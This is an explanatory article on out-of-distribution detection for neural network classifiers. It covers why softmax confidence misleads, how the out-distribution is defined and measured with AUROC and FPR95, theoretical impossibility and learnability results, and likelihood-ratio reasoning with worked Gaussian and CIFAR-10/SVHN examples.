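# Defining the out-distribution in out-of-distribution detection for neural networks

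## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what is an out-distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input to a neural network comes from the same source as the data it learned from. Such a source is called a probability distribution, a rule that fixes how often each possible input turns up. European and Chinese road signs have different distributions, so a car whose sign reader learned only from European signs is unprepared for a street in China. If a detector flags a Chinese sign, the car can hand control to a person. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review for engineers who have to argue that a vehicle or robot is safe. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the name "OOD detection" to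 2017. Much of the research since then concerns image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A neural network classifier often stays highly confident on unfamiliar inputs because of how it turns an input into an answer. If its confidence always dropped on such inputs, a separate detector would be unnecessary.

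A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights and adds learned offsets. Every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer receives the pixels, the last produces the answer, and the numbers passed between layers are the network's features.

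In a classifier the last layer produces one number per class, $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and a function called the softmax converts these into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. The probabilities of the listed classes add up to one, so the network cannot answer "none of these". The exponential also turns moderate gaps between outputs into probabilities close to one. With ten classes, one output of 5 and nine outputs of 0 give a confidence of 94%. If the largest output is 10 instead, the confidence exceeds 99.9%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%.

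Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these predictions follow from the structure of ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, then $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it. Each output then changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the largest output and the others grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every input $x$, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in a region.

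The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, but the same behavior occurs in images to some degree. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a normally trained image classifier was almost certain of a class, then moved the result back into the allowed range of pixel values. The classifier's confidence was above 95% for 99.9% of these images.

### From an OOD score to a decision

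A detector computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. A higher score means the input is more likely not from the training distribution. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for these methods, the detector rejects the input if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. The simplest OOD score for a classifier is one minus its confidence. This is essentially the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, who found that confidence, though misleading by itself, tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

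An OOD detector classifies one input at a time. An engineer with a thousand photographs from a new camera could compare averages and notice a small change, but the detector has only one photograph for each decision. Even when two groups of images have clearly different average OOD scores, their scores can overlap enough that the detector misclassifies many individual images.

### Two distributions, P and Q

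*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines the task using two distributions over the space of all images. The training data come from P, called the in-distribution, and the other distribution, Q, is called the out-distribution. Each test image is drawn from either P or Q, and the detector must determine which.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, make the switch a fair coin and define the error of a detector $G$ as

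$$L(P, Q; G) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr_{x \sim P}[G \text{ rejects } x] + \Pr_{x \sim Q}[G \text{ accepts } x]\Big)$$

Anyone with held-out data from P can estimate the first term. The second has no value until someone says what Q is.

Zhang and colleagues note that earlier papers, including the theoretical ones, never defined what may count as Q, and they offer a definition. Roughly, Q is out-of-distribution relative to P if almost all of Q's probability falls where P has practically none. They apply this to inputs together with their labels, so pictures of cars qualify relative to a dataset of animals. The definition rules out a Q that largely overlaps with P, but it admits cars, house numbers and television static, and provides no basis for choosing among them.

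In experiments the researcher makes the choice, usually by taking a second dataset. The network learns from one dataset, whose unused test images stand for P, and images from another dataset stand for Q. Yang and colleagues give as their example a pair that recurs throughout the field:

- CIFAR-10 supplies P. It consists of 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
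- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) supplies Q. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*, it holds digits cropped from house numbers in Google Street View, with 73,257 training and 26,032 test images in the version that matters here.

CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, both consist of color images of the same size, so a network built for CIFAR-10 will assign an SVHN image to one of its ten classes. A person could easily tell the two datasets apart. The normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on house numbers, all of which it misclassified because none of its classes fits them.

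### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector assigns these invented OOD scores to five images from each side:

| Source | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (P) | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10, 0.45 |
| SVHN (Q) | 0.03, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random input from Q gets a higher OOD score than a random input from P. The SVHN image at 0.03 scores higher than two CIFAR-10 images, the one at 0.30 scores higher than four, and the remaining three score higher than all five. The SVHN image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5. If the two rows were swapped, the AUROC would be 0.16, worse than guessing, because the detector would still separate the groups fairly well but would tend to give the CIFAR-10 images the higher scores.

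FPR95 is the share of out-distribution inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With five CIFAR-10 images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must lie just above 0.45. Two of the five SVHN images score below it, so the FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. AUROC covers all thresholds, while FPR95 uses a single strict one, which a few odd in-distribution images can force up. When the classifier of Hein and colleagues used its confidence for detection, it reached an AUROC of 0.850 on SVHN, close to the toy example. But its FPR95 was 78%, meaning that it accepted nearly four in five house numbers as in-distribution.

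"FPR" stands for "false positive rate", but papers disagree about which inputs count as positive. The definition used here follows Liang and colleagues, who count in-distribution inputs as positives. If out-distribution inputs are the positives instead, as in Zhang and colleagues, the measure becomes the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of out-distribution inputs, and the toy example gives 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

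### Kinds of shift

Semantic shift is a change in what the inputs show, such as new classes. For example, someone might give the CIFAR-10 classifier a photograph of a mushroom. Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look while the labels keep their meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry picture of a dog, which a good classifier should still label "dog".

For an input $x$ with label $y$, Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$ that leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. Semantic shift changes $p(y)$, and Yang and colleagues point out that $p(x)$ then changes too. In both cases, the detector therefore receives unusual inputs without the true labels that would distinguish the two kinds of shift. Most research aims to detect only semantic shift, though researchers disagree about which changes should count. SVHN mixes the two when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution.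 SVHN's digits are not among CIFAR-10's ten classes, and its close-up crops also look different from photographs of whole objects, so success on this pair could come from either difference.

A second distinction is between near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD data, which hardly resemble them at all. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a photograph of a pickup truck is near-OOD and a close-up of a house number is far-OOD. CIFAR-10 has automobile and truck classes, but Krizhevsky notes that neither includes pickup trucks. They have their own class in CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 other classes. Zhang and colleagues classify CIFAR-100 as near-OOD and the house-number dataset as far-OOD, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same grouping.

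The labels "near" and "far" depend on how distance is judged. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to judge nearness by meaning and grouped the test sets by how hard they are to detect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead measures distances with CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. By this measure, SVHN falls into a middle group for CIFAR-10, while photographs of places and textures are far. Test sets labelled far are also not always easier to detect than those labelled near. The classifier of Hein and colleagues did slightly worse on SVHN (AUROC 0.850) than on CIFAR-100 (0.856).

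### Two families of detector

Yang and colleagues sort detection methods into four groups. To follow most of the debate about Q, readers need only a coarser division based on the information the detector uses.

One family of detectors uses the outputs or features of a classifier. It includes the confidence baseline and methods that measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Liang and colleagues refined the baseline by dividing the last layer's outputs by a large constant before the softmax and by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. The pixel change tends to affect in-distribution images more. Together, these steps cut the FPR95 of one network from 34.7% to 4.3% with CIFAR-10 as P and cropped images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, as Q. Detectors of this family need a classifier, and they will probably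 miss whatever it learned to ignore.

The other family uses a deep generative model, a network trained to approximate P, which needs no class labels. The relevant models give each input a likelihood, the density $p(x; \theta)$ under the model with parameters $\theta$, and the natural OOD score is $-\log p(x; \theta)$. The reasoning is that a classifier was probably trained on few examples where the density is low, so one should reject its predictions there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, traced this proposal to 1994 and tested it on modern models.

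Likelihood failed as a detection score when a generative model called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on SVHN house numbers, because the model gave the house numbers higher likelihood. Likelihood was measured in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. With 3,072 pixel values per image, this is a difference of about 3,300 bits between the average images. In the histograms, the whole group of SVHN images is shifted toward higher likelihood, so a detector that rejects low-likelihood inputs would do worse than guessing. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

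### What the training data leave open

Whichever family a detector belongs to, its builder starts with a sample from P. The builder can use this sample to train the network and set a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, but not to predict how many abnormal inputs the threshold will let through. Hein and colleagues tested one normally trained CIFAR-10 network, with 50,000 training images, on four kinds of abnormal input. It accepted 67% of classroom photographs, 72% of CIFAR-100 images, 78% of SVHN images and 82% of smoothed random noise images.

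A training set cannot include examples of everything else because, as Liang and colleagues observe, there can be infinitely many of them. They tuned their method on 1,000 images held out from each out-distribution dataset and tested it on the rest, although they report that the choice of tuning images appears to matter little. Zhang and colleagues object that such tuning gives overoptimistic results, and they tune on classes that do not appear in the test, but someone still has to choose those classes. The CIFAR-10 images provide information only about P, and a proof shows that no detector can be reliable without some restriction on Q.

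## Why can no detector work against every out-distribution?

In its broadest form, OOD detection leaves the out-distribution Q unspecified, and a detector should reject any input that comes from a distribution other than P. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that this is impossible. Even a detector that computes its OOD score from exact knowledge of P does no better than guessing on some out-distributions.

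### Detection as a test on a single input

Statisticians call a test of whether data fit a given distribution a goodness-of-fit test. In OOD detection the data consist of one input $x$, and the test chooses between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: x \sim P \qquad\qquad H_A: x \sim Q \text{ for some } Q \neq P$$

The test rejects $H_0$ if the OOD score $S(x)$ is too high. Its power is the share of inputs from Q that it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of inputs from P that it rejects.

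Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUROC is the area under the curve of power plotted against false alarm rate for all thresholds. A detector that ignores its input and rejects 5% of inputs at random has a power and a false alarm rate of 5%. If the two rates are equal at every threshold, the AUROC is 0.5.

### The impossibility proof

An OOD score reduces all the pixel values of an image to one number. Many different images usually share the same number, so the detector cannot distinguish them. Proposition 1 of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath uses this loss of information to show that there is an out-distribution on which the detector fails.

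The proposition's only condition is that, for a set of OOD scores that occurs with positive probability under P, $S(x)$ does not determine $x$. Under this condition, the proof constructs distributions Q, different from P, for which power equals the false alarm rate at every threshold.

1. Split a draw from P into two stages. First draw a value $s$ of the OOD score, with the frequency it has under P. Then draw an input from among those with $S(x) = s$, in the proportions they have under P. The result is an ordinary draw from P.
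2. For the values $s$ covered by the condition, pick a group $A_s$ of inputs that all have OOD score $s$. Choose it so that its share $a_s$ of the inputs with that OOD score lies strictly between 0 and 1.
3. To define Q, keep the first stage and change the second. Multiply the probability of the group $A_s$ by a factor $t$ between 0 and 1, then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. The group's share falls to

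$$\frac{t\,a_s}{t\,a_s + (1 - a_s)} < a_s$$

4. Q therefore differs from P, because it produces inputs from these groups less often.
5. The first stage is the same for both, so $S(x)$ has the same distribution under Q as under P. Any threshold rejects equal shares of the two, and the AUROC is 0.5.

If the group makes up half of the inputs with a given OOD score and $t$ is one third, its share drops from 50% to 25%. Changing the group or $t$ gives another out-distribution, so every such detector fails against infinitely many of them.

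The condition fails for an OOD score that gives practically every input its own value. But the detector must still turn that score into a decision to accept or reject, and many inputs share each decision. At any fixed threshold, the same construction therefore works with the decision in place of the OOD score. It also works against several detectors run side by side, because their combined output is still a single decision.

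Some out-distributions are even worse for the detector than those in the proof. Suppose that Q is the half of P with the lowest OOD scores. A random input from P falls in the upper half with probability one half, and then it always has a higher OOD score than an input from Q. If it falls in the lower half, the two inputs are equally likely to have the higher score. The input from Q therefore has the higher score with probability 0.25, which is the AUROC.

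### A two-dimensional example

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath illustrate the result with a P simple enough to draw. Each input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\log 2\pi - \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2}$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so all points on a circle around the origin have the same density. Anyone who moves points along these circles changes the distribution without changing how often each density occurs. Two out-distributions do this:

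- Q starts with a point from P and flips the sign of $x_2$ if the point lies in the upper left or lower right quadrant. All points end up in the other two quadrants.
- R starts with a point from P and moves it to a point $(z, z)$ at the same distance from the origin. All points end up on one diagonal line.

A single draw from P shows what happens:

| Distribution | Point | Distance from origin | $\log p$ |
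|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.20, −0.50) | 1.30 | −2.68 |
| Q | (1.20, 0.50) | 1.30 | −2.68 |
| R | (0.92, 0.92) | 1.30 | −2.68 |

The same holds for every other draw. A detector that rejects low-density points with a false alarm rate of 5% rejects all points more than 2.45 from the origin. Exactly 5% of Q and 5% of R also lie that far out. The detector already uses the true density of P, so a better model of P would not improve the result.

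Every OOD score computed from $\log p$ alone has the same weakness. For example, the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues measures how far $-\log p(x)$ lies from its average over the training data, so it rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. In the Gaussian example, the average is close to 2.84, and all three points in the table lie 0.16 away from it. This distance has the same distribution under P, Q and R because $\log p$ does.

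Other detectors would catch Q and R. One that rejects points whose coordinates have the same sign rejects all of Q but also half of P, for an AUROC of 0.75. One that rejects points with $x_1 = x_2$ separates R from P perfectly, because a point drawn from P has probability zero of lying exactly on that line, but it catches nothing from Q. Each detector works because its designer knew how the out-distribution differs from P.

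### One class of CIFAR-10 as the out-distribution

A similar problem arises with real images if P is CIFAR-10 and Q consists only of its horse images. Every image from Q could then also have come from P.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a random image from P is a random image from a randomly chosen class. If we measure a detector's AUROC for P against each class, the average of the ten AUROCs equals its AUROC for P against itself, which is exactly 0.5. So a detector that does better than guessing on one class must do worse than guessing on at least one other.

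Someone who knew that Q was horses could use a perfect horse recognizer as the detector. It would reject all of Q but only the tenth of P that shows horses, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. With any of the other nine classes as Q, the same recognizer has an AUROC of 0.45, so the ten values again average 0.5.

Most engineers would not want to reject the horses, since the classifier has learned to recognize them. Proposition 1 is limited for this reason, because all the out-distributions in its proof lie inside the support of P (the set of inputs that P can produce), and accepting such inputs may be harmless. Researchers disagree about whether out-distributions of practical interest, such as SVHN, overlap with the training distribution in this way.

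Proposition 1 also does not rule out good detectors for a restricted family of out-distributions. For example, if Q never produces an input that P can produce, and the builder knows P exactly, then the density $p(x)$ is zero for inputs from Q and positive for inputs from P, so it separates them without error.

### One input or many

The impossibility also depends on the detector judging each input alone. One photograph of a horse is no evidence against CIFAR-10 as its source, but twenty horse photographs in a row are overwhelming evidence, because P would produce such a run with probability $10^{-20}$. In the Gaussian example, ten points from Q all lie in the same two quadrants, which happens under P with a probability of about one in a thousand.

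More inputs help only if the test measures something that differs between the distributions. A test that uses only $\log p$ could fail to detect anything unusual in a million points from Q. Statisticians therefore also use omnibus tests, which compare the whole observed distribution with the expected one. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) notes that these tests are typically consistent, meaning that their power against any fixed alternative approaches 100% as the sample grows.

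Even so, an omnibus test is sensitive to only a few kinds of difference at any given sample size. Janssen treats each way of deforming P as a direction in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the strength of the deformation as a distance $K$ in that direction. For any test with false alarm rate $\alpha$ and any set of mutually perpendicular directions,

$$\sum_i (\text{largest gap between power and } \alpha \text{ in direction } i)^2 \;\le\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2} - 1\right)$$

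where the largest gap covers all deformations up to strength $K$. The right-hand side is a fixed budget that the test spreads over infinitely many directions.

With a false alarm rate of 5% and $K = 2$, the budget is about 2.55. A power of 50% in one direction uses up $0.45^2$, or about 0.20, so no test can reach 50% power in more than twelve perpendicular directions. Yet a test designed for any one of these directions would reach 64% power in that direction.

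Janssen proves the same bound for every sample size, with strength measured relative to what can be detected at that sample size. More data make smaller deformations detectable but do not increase the number of directions in which a test does well. Janssen calls the result unsurprising and advises statisticians to find out which alternatives their tests favor. Using the data to choose the test does not solve the problem in general, since Janssen (2003) reports in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* that no adaptive test is superior overall.

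An OOD detector has a harder task than these tests because it usually has to judge each input before the classifier's answer is used. A builder can sometimes relax this requirement if inputs arrive in groups. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, suggest studying detectors that receive a batch of unlabeled test inputs. Such detectors could, for example, estimate how many of the inputs come from Q.

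### What can a detector learn from samples of P?

Proposition 1 assumes that the builder knows P exactly. In practice the builder has only a sample, which causes problems even when Q lies entirely outside P. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which deals with how much data an algorithm needs to come close to the best possible result.

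Let $\alpha$ now stand for the share of test inputs that come from Q. For a detector $G$, the error that Chen and colleagues defined for $\alpha = \tfrac12$ becomes

$$R_\alpha(G) = (1-\alpha)\Pr_{x \sim P}[G \text{ rejects } x] + \alpha \Pr_{x \sim Q}[G \text{ accepts } x]$$

Fang and colleagues also count misclassified inputs from P as errors.

The algorithm receives $n$ samples from P and none from Q, and chooses a detector from a fixed collection, such as all networks with a given architecture. OOD detection is learnable for a set of possible pairs (P, Q) if one algorithm gets close to the lowest error available in the collection on every pair, and the remaining gap is within a bound that is the same for all pairs and shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

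Their first negative results concern overlap between P and Q, as in the horse example. A detector that accepts everything has error $\alpha$, and one that rejects exactly the horses has error $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Accepting horses is better if fewer than one in eleven test inputs come from Q, and rejecting them is better if more do. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that learning fails whenever three conditions hold: the set of pairs includes one with overlap, $\alpha$ can take any value, and the collection of detectors includes some that make practically no errors on P and others that make practically none on Q. OOD detection is therefore not learnable over the set of all pairs unless every detector in the collection makes the same decisions.

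*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2022 paper, shows that the problem remains under AUROC, which does not depend on $\alpha$. The best possible AUROC is 0.95 whether Q is horses or frogs. To reach it, a detector must rank horses above everything else in the first case and frogs above everything else in the second. A detector that ranks horses first and frogs second gets 0.95 against horses but only 0.85 against frogs. Data from P alone give no basis for choosing between the two rankings.

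Requiring P and Q to have disjoint supports removes the overlap, but Fang and colleagues show that learning can still fail. Their theorem uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a collection of detectors can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees that learning works in ordinary classification, where the training data include examples of every class. In OOD detection with disjoint supports, however, learning fails if the collection has a finite VC dimension, for every point it contains a detector that rejects that point, and there is no limit on how many points a detector in it can accept.

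### When learning succeeds

Fang and colleagues also identify several situations in which learning is possible. For fully connected networks and disjoint supports, learning is possible exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The simplest strategy in that case is to memorize the training inputs and accept only those. With enough data, the training set will contain nearly everything that P produces.

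Digital images meet the condition in principle, since there are only $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR-10 images. But that number has about 7,400 digits, and a guarantee that assumes unlimited data provides little assurance for a training set of 50,000 images.

A second result applies if only finitely many in-distributions are possible and inputs stay within a bounded range. Learning then works exactly when, for each P, a single detector is nearly the best available on P and on every Q that may accompany it. The allowed out-distributions must therefore be limited enough for one detector to handle them all. Fang and colleagues conclude that one should not expect a universal algorithm.

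### Disjoint supports are not enough

The negative result for disjoint supports depends on a limited collection of detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a more flexible collection does not solve the problem, even when they allow every possible detector and relax what counts as learning.

A problem is uniformly learnable here if one sample size, fixed in advance for the desired accuracy, is enough for every pair (P, Q). It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops and succeeds, even if it needs more samples for some P than for others, with no limit that holds for every P. Even this weaker kind of learning is impossible when we know only that the supports of P and Q are disjoint.

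Their proof compares two situations on the number line:

- In the first, P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and Q always produces the number 2. A good detector must accept nearly the whole interval.
- In the second, P is the same except for a tiny gap somewhere in the interval. The probability missing from the gap moves to the number 3, and Q always produces one number inside the gap. A good detector must reject that number.

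If the gap has a width of one billionth, a sample of 50,000 numbers will almost certainly not show whether it exists. The algorithm therefore chooses its detector in the same way in both situations. The gap could be anywhere, so to be safe in the second situation the algorithm must be unlikely to accept any particular number. As a result, it will reject much of P in the first situation.

Garov and Chaudhuri work out the balance between the two errors. Suppose that the algorithm's expected error is at most $r$ in every situation. In the second, it can accept the number from Q with probability at most $r/\alpha$, apart from an amount that vanishes as the gap shrinks. This holds for every possible position, so in the first situation the detector accepts on average at most a share $r/\alpha$ of the interval. Its error there is at least $(1-\alpha)(1 - r/\alpha)$, and this in turn cannot exceed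 $r$. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r \ge \alpha(1-\alpha)$$

If half of the test inputs come from Q, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 25% on some pair. Guessing has an expected error of 50%, and a detector designed for that pair would make no errors. The same construction disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when learning succeeds, because it works even for a collection of detectors with VC dimension 1.

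### What a fixed distance adds

Learning becomes possible if every input from Q lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every input that P can produce. For this case, Garov and Chaudhuri give a simple algorithm that accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example and rejects it otherwise. This detector never accepts anything from Q. As the training set grows, the accepted regions cover more of P, so false alarms become rare.

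Without further assumptions this learning is only non-uniform, meaning the required sample size depends on the pair, because P may spread over an arbitrarily large region. If the region has a known maximum diameter, one sample size works for all pairs. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results for disjoint supports if the density of P or of Q cannot change too abruptly. If the density of Q is smooth, Q cannot concentrate on a single point, and little of it lies close to any input that P can produce. If only the density of P is smooth, Q may still be a single point, but little of P lies close to it, so the algorithm can accept only the regions where P is dense enough. They also study in-distributions with convex support, meaning the straight line between any two possible inputs contains only possible inputs.

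| What is known about P and Q | Learnable if the sample size may depend on P? | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if P has bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, smooth density for P or Q | Yes | Yes, if P has bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, P convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
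| Disjoint supports, P convex and with a density (two or more dimensions) | Yes | No |

These positive results do not yet explain why detectors work on images. The proof for separated supports divides the space into small cubes and requires enough samples to reach every cube that matters. In 3,072 dimensions, even if $\tau$ is half the diameter of P, the proof's bound on the number of cubes has more than 7,000 digits. Real photographs probably occupy a tiny part of this space, so a detector may need far fewer samples, but the theorem does not show how many. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that theory does not yet fully explain why OOD detection works in practice, and suggest that benchmark data may have favorable properties and that average cases may be easier than the worst cases in the proofs.

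The builder must also know $\tau$ in advance and decide how to measure distance. Raw pixel values are a poor basis for this. If they range from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image makes it slightly brighter and moves it a distance of 5.5. Repainting a ten-by-ten-pixel patch, changing each value by 0.3, moves the image only 5.2, although the patch could hide an animal's head. Garov and Chaudhuri note that P and Q may instead be well separated in the features of a suitably trained network. Which out-distributions count as distant then depends on what that network has learned to distinguish.

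## What is the best detector once the out-distribution is named, and what is assumed when it is not?

If the builder knows the in-distribution density $p(x)$ and the out-distribution density $q(x)$, no OOD score has a higher AUROC for that pair than the likelihood ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. A detector that uses $p(x)$ alone is a special case in which the builder has assumed a $q(x)$ without stating it.

### The likelihood ratio test

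The result follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), which *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) applies to this problem. Among all tests with a given false alarm rate, the most powerful rejects $x$ when $q(x)/p(x)$ exceeds some threshold $c$.

To see why, take any other test with the same false alarm rate. Let $A$ be the inputs that only the ratio test rejects, and $B$ the inputs that only the other test rejects. The false alarm rates are equal, so P gives $A$ and $B$ the same probability. Everywhere in $A$ the density $q$ is more than $c$ times $p$, and everywhere in $B$ it is at most $c$ times $p$. Therefore

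$$Q(A) \;\ge\; c\,P(A) \;=\; c\,P(B) \;\ge\; Q(B)$$

and the ratio test catches at least as much of Q. This holds at every false alarm rate, so the ratio maximizes the AUROC too. Only the ranking of inputs matters, which means that $\log q(x) - \log p(x)$ works equally well.

Bayes' rule leads to the same ranking. If a share $\alpha$ of test inputs comes from Q, the probability that a particular input does is

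$$\Pr(Q \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{p(x)}{q(x)}}$$

Suppose 1% of inputs come from Q. An input with a likelihood ratio of 10 has a 9% chance of having come from Q, and an input with a ratio of 1,000 has a 91% chance. A different $\alpha$ would change these probabilities and the sensible threshold, but not the ranking of the inputs.

### One in-distribution and four out-distributions

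Let P be the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$, where $N(m, s^2)$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Its density is highest at 0, so a detector that rejects low-density inputs rejects those far from 0. If Q is $N(0,\sigma^2)$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\exp\!\left(\frac{x^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big)\right)$$

For $\sigma$ above 1, the ratio grows with distance from 0, and the best rule is to reject low-density inputs. For $\sigma$ below 1, the ratio shrinks with distance, and the best rule is to reject the inputs nearest to 0, where P has its highest density. The low-density rule has an AUROC of $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sigma$, which is 0.94 for $\sigma = 10$ and 0.06 for $\sigma = 0.1$.

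If Q is $N(3,1)$, the ratio is $e^{3x-4.5}$. It increases with $x$, so the best rule rejects large positive inputs and accepts large negative ones.

| Inputs rejected first | $N(0,10^2)$ | $N(0,0.1^2)$ | $N(3,1)$ | $N(-3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from 0 (low density) | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Near 0 (high density) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Large positive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

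All three rules use exact knowledge of P, so a poor model of P can't explain their failures. The low-density rule does well in three of the four columns, which probably explains much of its appeal. Against $N(3,1)$ it scores only 0.01 below the best rule, and unlike that rule it also catches $N(-3,1)$. If a builder thinks these two equally likely and takes their average as $q$, the likelihood ratio grows with the distance from 0, so the low-density rule is best. But it is nearly useless against $N(0,0.1^2)$. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it rejects inputs more than 1.96 from 0, which include 84% of draws from $N(0,10^2)$ and practically none from $N(0,0.1^2)$.

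### Density alone is a ratio with a constant on top

If $q(x)$ is the same constant for every input, then $q(x)/p(x)$ is large exactly where $p(x)$ is small, so rejecting inputs with low $p(x)$ is the likelihood ratio test against a uniform out-distribution. Zhang and Wischik credit this reading to Bishop, whose 1994 paper proposed density thresholding and used a constant to represent inputs spread over a large area. $N(0,10^2)$ is nearly uniform between $-3$ and $3$, where its density varies by about 4%.

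A uniform distribution over images produces television static, because every pixel value is an independent random number. Each value has 256 possibilities, so every image has a negative log-likelihood of 8 bits per dimension under this distribution. The CIFAR-10 Glow model averages 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on house numbers. Compared with the uniform distribution, that gives about 13,900 and 17,200 bits of evidence per image against static. The model works properly as a detector of static, since neither kind of image resembles static and the smoother house numbers resemble it even less than the photographs do.

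### The constant depends on the coordinates

A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. If $f$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of the same input in the new coordinates is

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = p(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Stretching lowers the density, and squeezing raises it.

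Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this formula to show how little a density reveals about an input by itself. Their argument is easy to follow for $P = N(0,1)$. Replace each $x$ by the share of P that lies below it. The new coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, every input has density 1, and the low-density rule cannot rank anything. Now use instead the coordinate

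$$z = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{1+|t|}\,dt$$

By the formula above, the density at the point corresponding to $x$ is $1+|x|$, which is lowest at the center and rises toward the tails. The low-density rule now rejects inputs near 0 first, and its AUROC against $N(0,10^2)$ falls from 0.94 to 0.06, although neither P nor Q has changed.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that the same trick works in any number of dimensions if P has a positive density on a convex region. For almost any positive function, a suitable change to a single coordinate makes that function the density. They also show that, in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two inputs without changing the overall distribution. So it is not enough to transform the data into a familiar distribution such as a Gaussian and reject inputs that land where its density is low.

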